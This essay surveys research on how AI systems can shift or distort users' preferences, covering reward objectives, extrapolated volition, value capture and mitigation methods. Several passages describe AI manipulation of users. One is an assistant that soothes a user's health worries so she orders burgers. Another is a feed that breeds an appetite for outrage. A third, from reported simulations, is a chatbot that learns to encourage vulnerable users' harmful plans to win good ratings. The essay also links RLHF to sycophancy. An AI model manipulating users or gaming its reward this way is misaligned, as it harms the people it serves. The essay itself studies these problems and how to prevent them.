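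One could instead give a person's past, present and future selves a vote each. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that nobody knows how to weight these selves, and that this approach treats a person as a series of moments instead of someone who leads one life. An AI could also easily rig the vote. Its actions partly determine which future selves exist, so it could produce a majority that approves of what it did.

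### Humanity's extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky wrote about Fred to introduce a proposal for an AI far more powerful than Alice's assistant. This AI would first work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had matured together, then act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement would not be decided by a simple majority vote.

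Yudkowsky expected the extrapolation to go wrong in various ways. A person's future wishes may be unpredictable, which he calls spread. They may be contradictory (muddle), as when she would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. Or they may be so remote from her present outlook that nobody could explain them to her (distance).

His AI would therefore need much more agreement to steer humanity towards something than to prevent something. Suppose there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That might not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

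The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had long been attracted to the idea that what people should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value. In Carlsmith (2021), *On the limits of idealized values*, he argues that this idea can't settle what people should value in the way many hope, because there are many ways to idealise someone and no neutral way to choose between them. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but would say afterwards that it had opened their eyes. If a person's values are whatever the ideal procedure produces, we can't use those values to decide whether the procedure should include the novel.

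Full information makes this problem worse, because a mind that could hold it would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to create a world of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, but can't explain why in terms he would understand. He would rather create a field of happy puppies, which it tells him would be a terrible mistake. He doubts there is a fact about which of them is right, and concludes that people have to decide for themselves how far to trust their hypothetical selves.

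Yudkowsky has a partial answer. The galaxy-sized mind's wishes are very distant, so his AI would be slow to act on them. He also wanted the AI to extrapolate people's wishes the way they would want it to. If this means the way they would want after reflection, someone must already have decided how they should reflect. If it means the way they want now, the AI gives their present opinions about how to extrapolate more authority than their other present opinions.

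Careful thought could also lead people to different views, as Forethought expects, so there may be little agreement to find. If the search for agreement gave a hopelessly chaotic result, Yudkowsky's plan was for it to fail visibly and safely.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues use the dynamic-reward model to state the problem precisely. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every condition that the person could be in. In other words, no policy gives the highest expected value of

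Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), added up over the steps t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

for every θ in Θ. Here θ has no time subscript because one version of the person judges everything that happens.

People's judgments can change without creating this kind of ambiguity. If Alice loves her walks in spring and only likes them in winter, but would always rather go than stay at home, an assistant that encourages them does best by both her spring and winter judgments. Bob's case is ambiguous because his natural self and the believer he could become favour opposite policies.

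An AI system in an ambiguous case needs a rule about whose judgment counts, and the paper compares eight such rules. The table shows what each rule recommends if Bob starts in his natural condition and the system looks at least three steps ahead, except under myopic reward.

| Objective | How it scores the AI's actions | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Convert him | Often rewards influence |
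| Final reward | By their preferences at the end | Convert him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | By their preferences at the start | Leave him alone | Can cause lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences they would probably have had without the AI | Leave him alone | Gives up on improving people's preferences and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By their preferences at each step, but the AI may not alter how these develop | Leave him alone | May forbid nearly all action |
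| Myopic reward | By their present preferences, counting only the next step | Leave him alone | Makes the system less capable and can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | By every version of the person, each of whom must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Leave him alone | May forbid nearly all action |

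People often judge better in hindsight, which is a reason to use final reward. But final reward also gives the AI a reason to convert Bob, even if there is only one step, because it counts the +100 from the believer he becomes and ignores the −100 from his original self. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles RLHF, in which raters judge answers after reading them, and the resemblance may help to explain sycophancy.

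The paper's own proposal is ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable". A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one that can't be made better for any version without becoming worse for another. Reminding Alice to take her tablets would pass if every version of her welcomed it, but ordering the burger would fail if the Alice who made the first request objected. Each version can veto an action but not inaction, so the rule favours whatever happens when the AI does nothing.

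Five of the eight objectives leave Bob alone. The case of Diana and her AI trainer has the same numbers, so those five would also leave her tired on the sofa. Real-time and final reward would get her moving, but they would also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If it is right to nudge Diana and to leave Bob alone, no formula based only on the numbers can get both cases right. Privileged reward could, but only if the designers chose the energetic Diana and the original Bob for reasons outside the model.

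One reply is that the model leaves out something important, such as the fact that Bob's new beliefs are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that we could tell the cases apart with more detail, but they doubt that anyone could collect every relevant detail for a system used in many settings. Others might deny that the cases differ, because a tired woman who doesn't want an AI to bother her may be entitled to be left in peace.

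The two most cautious objectives achieve very little. In the paper's five examples, an AI using constrained real-time reward never goes beyond the default action. An AI using ParetoUD does so once, for a man who always drinks one glass of water fewer than he aims to. It makes him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three glasses and drinks the two he originally wanted. The researchers are unsure whether even this is desirable. A social media feed also has no neutral default, because any selection of posts might influence Ruth.

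They conclude that developers must choose between building systems that do little and making contestable judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a general theory of how to do it.

### Norms for the AI's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for the right preferences. They think an AI system should follow norms suited to its role and use people's preferences as evidence of what matters to them. On this view, the right response to Alice's burger might depend on the system. An app that only delivers food could reasonably bring it, whereas a health coach she was using to stick to a diet should at least remind her that she had asked for that help.

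They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. The people who compare answers for RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, which are standards for an assistant, rather than reporting what they would want as users.

For general-purpose systems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest starting from the ideal of a good assistant. This assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It recognises that someone's values can matter more than an immediate request, but lets those values change and doesn't manipulate them. It may also refuse to harm other people.

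This ideal doesn't fully settle Alice's case. An assistant might respect her values by refusing to order the burger, or leave room for them to change by ordering it. Perhaps a good assistant would mention her earlier request, ask whether she had changed her mind and then do as she said. This seems sensible, but it means obeying her latest request after a reminder, and Alice had asked for more than a reminder.

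The norms also have to come from somewhere, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate them. The main alternative is to combine everyone's preferences. Harsanyi proved that if individuals and the AI all satisfy certain axioms of rational choice, and the AI must prefer whatever everyone prefers, then it has to maximise a weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

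U₁(x) is the value of outcome x to the first person, and w₁ is that person's weight. The theorem doesn't determine the weights or how to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, a problem much like comparing Alice with her later self. A sum can also ignore legitimate claims. If developers asked users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that wrote copyrighted stories, most might say yes, whereas a negotiated norm could give the copyright holders a veto.

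People may fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that each party can use its own norms where a system hardly affects anyone else. In other cases, developers could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Relying on hypothetical agreement brings back some of the trouble with idealised preferences, because the result depends on how we imagine the negotiators. The proposal is more convincing for actual agreements, such as the rules of the road for self-driving cars, which people can inspect and change.

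### Recording why people want things

Preferences rank options without giving reasons. Edelman and colleagues point out that a ranking can't easily show that someone values health in order to be there for her children. Knowing the reason would help Alice's assistant. If she values health because she wants to feel lively and enjoy being active, an occasional burger may not matter much, but it may matter if her doctor has warned her about her heart.

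Written instructions can include reasons but are often too vague. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a chatbot told to "be helpful" when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. It could reasonably give the answers, refuse or explain the ideas behind them. They want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which record how someone's values support one another and distinguish those values from cravings, fads and social pressure.

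Oliver Klingefjord and others developed a method called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to when choosing how ChatGPT should respond in a difficult case, such as when a Christian girl is considering an abortion. Some people who first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible against abortion came to focus on whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The researchers combine these judgments into a graph and use it to look for the values that participants considered wisest.

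In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. That is encouraging on a subject as divisive as abortion, but a process that people find fair may not produce good values. The interviews could also influence the answers. In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, talking with chatbots that had been told not to promote any value temporarily shifted people's values. Edelman and colleagues describe work on thick models as still mostly theoretical. One open problem they list is how to tell whether an AI is helping someone think about her values or subtly manipulating her.

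### Who decides, if not the person?

People who defend preferences can accept much of this criticism and still ask who will decide, if not the person concerned. Harsanyi held that the ultimate test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants. If an assistant refuses Alice's order for the sake of her deeper values, it acts on somebody's theory of those values, and that theory may come from a company with its own interests. Alice can notice when the assistant ignores a preference she has stated, but she has no comparable way to check a claim about what an idealised Alice would want.

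Even Yudkowsky thought that people should rarely extrapolate one another's wishes, because they are bad at it and too inclined to interfere in others' lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky wrote, "that settles it". He made an exception for an immensely powerful AI, because a genie that explained why Fred's wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway would not help him. Everyday requests, such as ordering a burger, are far from that case.

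Supporters of negotiated norms can answer that people would still decide, but collectively. They can also argue that a single AI serving everyone's combined preferences would give enormous power to whoever decided how to weight them. But a collective decision can go against the individual. If most people thought that assistants should refuse to order fast food for anyone with a heart condition, Alice might reasonably feel that the choice was none of their business.

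Appealing to what Alice wants is less convincing when her own requests conflict. A defender of preferences could suggest that the assistant ask her at the start how she should be able to change her mind. She might choose a rule that any change takes effect the next day, like the limits people set on their phones in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. If she still wanted the change the next morning, the assistant would start ordering fast food for her. This delay would protect her from a passing craving without requiring the assistant to have a theory of her true self. The delay would protect her much less if the assistant had spent months soothing her worries, because the assistant would have helped make her calm about the change she was confirming.

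## When does a change in someone's preferences count as distortion?

Alice's assistant changed what she wanted by soothing her worries about her health, but a good doctor might have soothed them too. Teachers, friends and advertisers also change what people want. A change in preferences is therefore not enough to prove harm, and anyone who calls it a distortion has to explain what is wrong with it.

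### Do wants have to be a person's own?

One answer is that a change counts as distortion when the seller created the want. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. It would make sense to find him the goods he wanted, however odd. But if he had raised the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them more, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith thought rich societies were in this position, because producers advertise to create wants and each person's purchases give the neighbours new ones.

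John Kenneth Galbraith accepted that a society could have good reason to satisfy wants with "bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins". He objected to defending production on the grounds that it satisfies wants when production created those wants. Suppose Ruth wants ten hours of conversation a week and gets eight from her friends. After a few months with a companion chatbot, she wants twenty hours and gets seventeen. The company could say it has more than doubled the conversation she gets, but she is now three hours short of what she wants instead of two.

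The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961) that people probably have no innate wants beyond food, shelter and sex, and that they learn all the others from the people around them. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any, for example, and schools try to give children a taste for literature. Hayek argued that if wants mattered less because they were learned, all of culture would matter less too.

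Hayek was right that the origin of a want doesn't settle how much it matters. But he conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. He thought no producer could, because its rivals are also trying to influence people, and because people learn more from one another than from any seller.

In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot barely changed people's opinions, which suggests that AI companies don't have that kind of control yet. But competition protects people only if the competitors push them in different directions. Advertisements for two brands of car partly cancel each other out, whereas two feeds trained on viewing time could each make Ruth more inclined to keep watching.

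Part of Galbraith's argument also still holds despite Hayek's reply. If a product has shaped what satisfies Ruth, her satisfaction is weaker evidence that the product is good for her, though it doesn't follow that the product is bad for her.

### Is there a true preference to distort?

The word "distortion" implies that there was an original to distort. Experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes one that they ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with bets like these:

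| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

Gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

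This inconsistency can cost people money. Suppose a woman prefers the safe bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. Someone could sell her the long shot for 12, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 8. She would be 4 chips poorer without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people kept these preferences and continued to lose money this way.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit these findings. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to address them. The reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

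Slovic argues that asking about price draws attention to the amounts of money. When the prizes were not money but things like a week's cinema pass, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur outside gambling. In another study, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

It is hard to say which answer is the true preference. Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. He compares this to a baseball umpire who says of his calls, "they ain't nothing till I call them". On this view, a chatbot that helps Ruth choose between two jobs may be helping to create her preference, and there may be no earlier ranking for it to distort. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw the same difficulty for doctors. If explaining the options helps to construct a patient's preferences, the doctor has to do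 it consciously and without dominating the patient.

Slovic's claim is mainly about complex and often unfamiliar choices. It applies less to settled preferences, such as Ruth's dislike of being lied to. The review article *Values and preferences: defining preference construction* points out that if "constructed" only means that context affects a preference, then all preferences are constructed, including very firm ones. People can also have a range of preferences without having a single ranking. If every fair way of putting the question leads Ruth to teaching or nursing, a chatbot that steers her into selling insurance has still moved her outside that range.

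### Does the influence bypass reasoning?

A second answer is that influence counts as distortion when it bypasses a person's reasoning, but not when it works through that reasoning. This explains what is wrong with a feed that keeps Ruth watching by appealing to her impulsive self, and why a friend who argues with her does nothing wrong.

But much good influence doesn't work through reasoning either. Kanwal and Tran cite Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desire through habit. Children learn to share by sharing, years before they can follow an argument for it. Adults pick up a love of jazz from friends who never argue for it.

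Reasoning can also mislead people. An AI system could tell Ruth only true things about a policy but leave out everything on the other side. She might weigh each fact carefully and still reach a conclusion she would have rejected if she had heard the rest.

A better test is whether the person would still accept the influence once she understood it. A woman who learns how her parents taught her to share has no reason to stop sharing, but a voter who learns that her chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against her has good reason to discount what it told her. In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed a similar test, under which a desire is a person's own only if she would not have resisted its development had she been paying attention to it. People who have learned never to resist anything pass this test too easily, so Christman added conditions about rationality and self-deception.

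### Did the person agree beforehand?

Suppose a man pays for an AI coach to persuade him to like exercise, and a shopping app secretly sends another man the same messages so that he will buy running shoes. Both men come to enjoy running. Only the second has cause to complain, because the first consented beforehand.

Consent is too strict as a general requirement. Ruth never agreed to become interested in woodworking, and young children can't give meaningful consent to their education. Consent also means less when people can't know what they are agreeing to. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. All the vampires say they love it, but no human can know what it is like, and becoming a vampire would change what the person cares about. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar. She suggests that people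 facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become, because they can't estimate how satisfying the new life would be.

Most uses of AI are less drastic. Someone can try a companion chatbot for a week and stop. But if she uses it for years, she may come to see her friends differently, and she can't learn what that would be like for her from the average results of a trial.

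In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a more gradual change. A student takes a music class because she hopes to love music she can't yet enjoy. She knows she doesn't fully grasp what is good about it, and she works to understand it better. She can renew her consent at every stage, knowing a little more each time. An AI tutor could help her without distorting what she wants.

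Someone who scrolls through a feed also takes one small step at a time, and could be said to agree to each. But the music student has a goal, so she can judge whether the last month of lessons brought her closer to it and change teachers if it didn't. After two years of angry posts, Ruth has developed a taste she was never aiming for.

### Is the person glad afterwards?

A child who hated practising the piano may be grateful for it at thirty, and someone may come to welcome an AI trainer's nudges to exercise. These changes would count as distortion if the test were whether the person consented beforehand, but not if it were whether they endorse the change later.

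Judging a change in someone's preferences by whether they approve of it has a weakness, because whatever changes the preferences can also produce the approval. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. On Elster's account, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the fox doesn't choose this belief. It forms without his awareness and relieves the discomfort of wanting something he can't have. *Sour Grapes* calls the resulting preferences adaptive. If someone then fenced off the grapes, the fox's lack of interest could hardly justify the fence, because he lost interest when he became convinced that he couldn't have them.

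Ruth could be in the fox's position. If her feed rarely shows her investigative reports, she may stop looking for them and later say she doesn't miss them. The company could then cite her answer as evidence that the feed suits her.

Not everyone who learns to want less is like the fox. Slovic quotes the Talmud's answer to who is rich: "One who is content with his portion." A person can come to that view deliberately, for reasons she can examine. A preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book contrasts a Buddhist with the fox, whose desires a blind mechanism has changed for him. It adds that if preferences could adapt without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so aiming to satisfy them would give us no guidance.

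One way to check whether someone is content without something only because they couldn't have it is to make it available. If Ruth spends a month with good reports in her feed and still prefers to do without them, that is stronger evidence that her contentment isn't just an adjustment to their absence.

The same weakness affects one of the constraints that Kanwal and Tran propose for AI systems, which they call reflective endorsement:

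D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened over a period, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will accept. D is high if the person, looking back, thinks some readily available alternative would have been better.

The example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, shows how this can go wrong. Let D be the difference between the score his final self gives to what happened and the score he gives to the best alternative. If the system shows him conspiracy theories for ten steps, he ends up a believer, scores those steps at 1,000 and can't think of anything better, so D is 0. If the system leaves him alone for all ten steps, he is content with that too, so D is again 0 and both policies pass. But if it leaves him alone for five steps and then converts him, the believer regrets the five steps he missed.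 He scores the whole period at 0 when he could have had 1,000, so D is 1,000 and the constraint penalises this policy most.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when the evaluation happens, and suggest, as one alternative, requiring endorsement over a longer window. That would help if the window included a time when Bob could still object. They also combine this constraint with four others, including a limit on how far a system may move someone from the path they would otherwise have taken.

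### How would the person have changed anyway?

That limit turns the comparison with life without the system into a formula:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ with the system], E[θₜ without it])

E[θₜ] is the person's expected preferences at time t, and d measures distance. The gap Δ(t) must never exceed a set maximum, and the sum of all the gaps must stay within a separate limit.

Suppose Ruth's interest in outrage would have stayed at 40 on a 100-point scale, but her feed raises it by 2 points a month. The gap between her actual interest and what it would have been is 2 points after one month, 4 after two, and so on. These monthly gaps add up to 90 after nine months and 110 after ten, so they exceed a budget of 100 in the tenth month. Adding up the gaps is useful when drift is so slow that Ruth never notices a step large enough to consent or object to.

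Because the formula compares averages, a feed equally likely to raise Ruth's interest by 30 points or lower it by 30 would count as having no influence. The maximum gap also limits the size of a change rather than its speed, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. A feed could reach the maximum in a day. Limiting speed would require a cap on how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

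Choosing the baseline is harder. Without her feed, Ruth might read novels, or she might watch cable news all evening. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the setting, and suggest a human tutor may be the right comparison for an educational system. They accept that comparing people with how they would be without intervention is not enough when their existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination. An AI could use up its whole budget helping a man stop drinking, and would use none of it if it left him to drink. The comparison can show how much a system has changed someone, but we still have to decide whether the change was bad.

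### Why manipulation and growth can look the same

Bob's and Diana's cases have identical numbers in the dynamic-reward model, so no rule based only on those numbers can nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues accept that designers could write a separate rule for each of two cases this simple. But a social media feed can influence people's hobbies, travel plans and choice of political party, and nobody could write a good rule for every such change in advance.

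In their model, three of the four standards also can't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Both object to the change beforehand and approve of it afterwards, and both end up equally far from how they would otherwise have been. Both changes are therefore distortion if the standard is prior consent, and neither is if the standard is later endorsement. A strict limit on influence rules out both. Only a standard about how the change was produced could distinguish them, and the model doesn't include that information. It doesn't specify, for example, whether Diana's "nudge" is a cheerful reminder or an hour of insults about her weight.

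Kanwal and Tran's more detailed model can help, because it represents beliefs separately from preferences and requires that a system not increase a person's factual errors. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would break that rule, but nudging Diana would not necessarily do so. Somebody still has to decide what counts as an error, and the rule deliberately leaves out moral disagreements. If one AI persuaded a banker to become a monk and another persuaded a monk to become a banker, both men could have equally accurate beliefs throughout. Judging that one has grown and the other has gone astray would then require a view about how to live.

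### When a number replaces a value

Some changes seem bad even though the person agreed to them, understood them and is happy with the result. Suppose Ruth starts posting pictures of her woodworking to share it with people who love the craft. The app counts the likes each picture gets. A year later she chooses projects that photograph well, and she thinks a chair is good if it gets a lot of likes.

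In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives that name to cases like this, in which someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over. People buy a fitness tracker to get healthier and come to care about their step count. Academics come to care more about citations than about understanding their subject. Nguyen worries that people stop adjusting their values to their own lives. Ruth could have developed an idea of good work that suited her own hands and her friends' houses, but she adopted a count of likes, which is the same measure for everyone.

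Value capture also hides mismeasurement, because once Ruth wants likes, the number of likes accurately measures what she wants. It can even satisfy another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, which limits conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, since someone who cares only about likes has no such conflict.

Callard's music student may go the other way, from wanting a good grade to loving music. But richer values aren't always better, since a person might reasonably drop many competing ambitions to look after her mother. It matters more whether Ruth can still tell when the number is misleading. If she makes a chair that she is sure is good and it gets three likes, she might conclude that likes are a poor measure of a chair's quality. If she concludes instead that the chair is bad, the number has replaced the value it was supposed to measure.

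### Which standards survive?

The process standard holds up best if distortion is defined as influence that depends on the person not understanding it. By that definition, covert persuasion is distortion even when it serves a good cause. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot learned to recognise vulnerable users and encourage their harmful plans. This was also distortion, because the encouragement would have meant much less to those users if they had known it was a way of getting good ratings. Schools, friendships and most recommendations do not count as distortion under this definition.

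A person's later endorsement of a change is still useful if they know how the change came about and have real alternatives. Alice's approval of her assistant meets neither condition until someone tells her what it did and she has had some time without its soothing. If she then still prefers burgers to a longer life, it is hard to call her preference distorted.

Prior consent isn't necessary for every change, but it matters more when a change is hard to undo. An AI that makes someone's faith unshakeable needs much better permission than one that recommends a film. Even informed permission may not be enough for the change in faith, because the believer would lose the ability to withdraw it. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a system unsure of what someone wants should keep that person's options open, which is a sensible rule for such cases. Comparing what someone wants with what they would have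 wanted without the system can't settle whether a change is a distortion, but a large gap is a good reason to investigate.

The ordinary feed remains a hard case. It may show Ruth angry posts because she clicks on them. Nobody is trying to change her, and she could learn how the ranking works and keep clicking. Whether her new taste for angry posts is a distortion depends largely on whether she would accept it after learning how she acquired it and trying a different feed.

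Researchers could study this by adding a stage to experiments like the one on X, in which the ranked feed changed which policies people considered most important. They could tell some participants how the feed had altered what they saw and which way opinions had moved, switch them to the other feed for a few weeks, and ask for their priorities again. Many would probably deny that the feed had affected them, so the researchers would have to compare their priorities with those of participants who also switched feeds for the same period but got no explanation.

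## What designs and laws try to prevent distortion

Engineers, companies and lawmakers have started trying to prevent distortion without agreeing on what it is, and their remedies aim at different outcomes. Asking Ruth more carefully what she wants reduces mismeasurement. Penalising a feed for changing what she wants reduces preference shift but may make lock-in more likely.

### Penalising predicted shifts

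*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* describes a method for penalising predicted shifts in a user's preferences. The method values each item according to three versions of her preferences: the ones she has at the time, the ones she started with, and the ones she would have developed if her feed had picked items at random.

score = r(now) + ν₁ × r(start) + ν₂ × r(random feed)

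Each r is the item's value to one version of the user, and the weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two comparison versions count. The researchers weighted all three terms equally. They used the random feed to estimate how people would change "naturally". Ideally they would have used someone who could see all the available content and choose freely, but nobody can do that.

Suppose a feed could show Ruth mostly one kind of content for a year. The table gives invented values for that content at the end of the year.

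| Content | To Ruth as this feed has made her | To Ruth as she started | To Ruth after a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry posts | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Investigative reports | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Woodworking videos | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

A feed that counts only the first column ranks angry posts above reports. Adding the other two columns puts reports first, because the other versions of Ruth don't share her new taste for outrage. But woodworking comes last for the same reason. The formula doesn't distinguish a new hobby from a bad habit, and the researchers accept that it will penalise some harmless changes. They also warn that relying only on the starting preferences would produce a system that tries to keep people as they are.

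They tested the method on simulated users whose choices were more predictable if they had certain tastes, which gave a recommender a reason to push them towards those tastes. An unpenalised recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 for engagement, but −0.08 when judged by the users' starting preferences and −1.09 by their random-feed preferences. With the penalty, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The penalty cut engagement by 30%, a large loss for a company, but engagement was only about 8% lower than for an unpenalised recommender that looked one step ahead.

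A real company would have to calculate these scores with a learned model of its users. When the researchers trained an unpenalised recommender on such a model, the model estimated its total at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. The estimate for the penalised recommender was much closer (15.15 against a true total of 15.52), so the model was less accurate for the recommender that more needed to be caught. The random feed is also an imperfect baseline, because on a platform full of outrage it will contain plenty of outrage, and the formula will count the resulting drift as natural.

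### Removing the reward for changing people

A penalised system can still profit from changing people if the gain is larger than the penalty. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the gain. Designers first mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. A user's preferences are a typical example. The system then judges each action by its effect on the reward, leaving out any effect that passes through the delicate part:

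score(a) = expected reward if the system takes action a, but the user's preferences develop as they would under a default action

They illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. A path-specific system calculates its reward as if the person would stay there whatever the robot did, so pushing would not increase that reward, and the robot takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route.

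Suppose Ruth has a 10% chance of clicking on an investigative report and an 8% chance of clicking on an angry post, but a year of seeing angry posts would raise her chance of clicking on them to 20%. A system that maximises clicks over a long enough period shows her angry posts. A path-specific system calculates next year's clicks as if that chance would still be 8%, so it shows her reports. If a friend gets her interested in angry posts, the path-specific system can take account of her new taste, so it has no reason to keep her tastes from changing.

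The method stops working if angry posts already get more clicks than other posts, because the system then shows them for today's clicks and Ruth's taste drifts anyway. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem when they tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift.

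The method is therefore safe only where unplanned influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust, since most people already withstand influence from many sources. The X experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because the ranked feed changed people's policy priorities even though its formula mostly predicts immediate reactions.

Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. In the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but let the system build their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. With a companion chatbot, though, growing attachment is one of the changes that most worry people. Experiments generally can't measure these path-specific effects over more than one step, so designers have to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions.

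### Asking people to reflect first

Neither method helps if the system misunderstands what Ruth wants. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tries to reduce such misunderstandings by having a language model help people work out their preferences. In the first study, 21 people watched a simulated character gather apples on a small grid it shared with others, and judged whether it behaved respectfully.

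Participants explained their verdicts on a few varied examples. The language model then guessed which features of the behaviour mattered to them, suggested others they might consider, and asked for their response. Next it looked for the example it was least sure about, using

uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

where each p is the probability the model gives to that verdict. Probabilities of 55% and 45% give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 95% and 5% give 0.1. The participant explained this example as well, and the model used the whole conversation to judge new ones.

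The system predicted participants' verdicts with 68% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A version without the reflective conversation scored 59%. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, and the system scored 65% with the conversation and 53% without it. A simple neural network trained on 30 of a person's verdicts reached 79% in that study, so the conversation seems most useful when a system has only a few examples to learn from.

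The conversation also changed some of the views it was meant to record. Several participants revised their idea of respect after the model suggested features they hadn't considered. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, and they may well be right. But participants gave their test verdicts after the conversation, so the model may have predicted those verdicts better partly because it had influenced them. A company using this method on Ruth could influence what she wants and then measure the result accurately.

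### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Chatbot developers also publish rules for how their models should treat users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. It says that helpfulness means more than following instructions or pleasing the user, and should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions". It also says Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". These two aims conflict when someone like Alice orders a burger after asking her assistant to refuse such requests.

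Anthropic does not want people to return to Claude out of compulsion, as they might to an app built to hold their attention. Under Claude's constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This is a version of reflective endorsement, and it requires Claude to judge what the person would endorse. Carlsmith, a philosopher and one of the constitution's two lead authors, has argued that there is no neutral way to idealise a person's values.

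The Model Spec is OpenAI's rulebook for its models. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its "No other objectives" rule, which states the company's intention to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Under a rule added in October 2025, models should support people's ties to the real world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. ChatGPT also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*.

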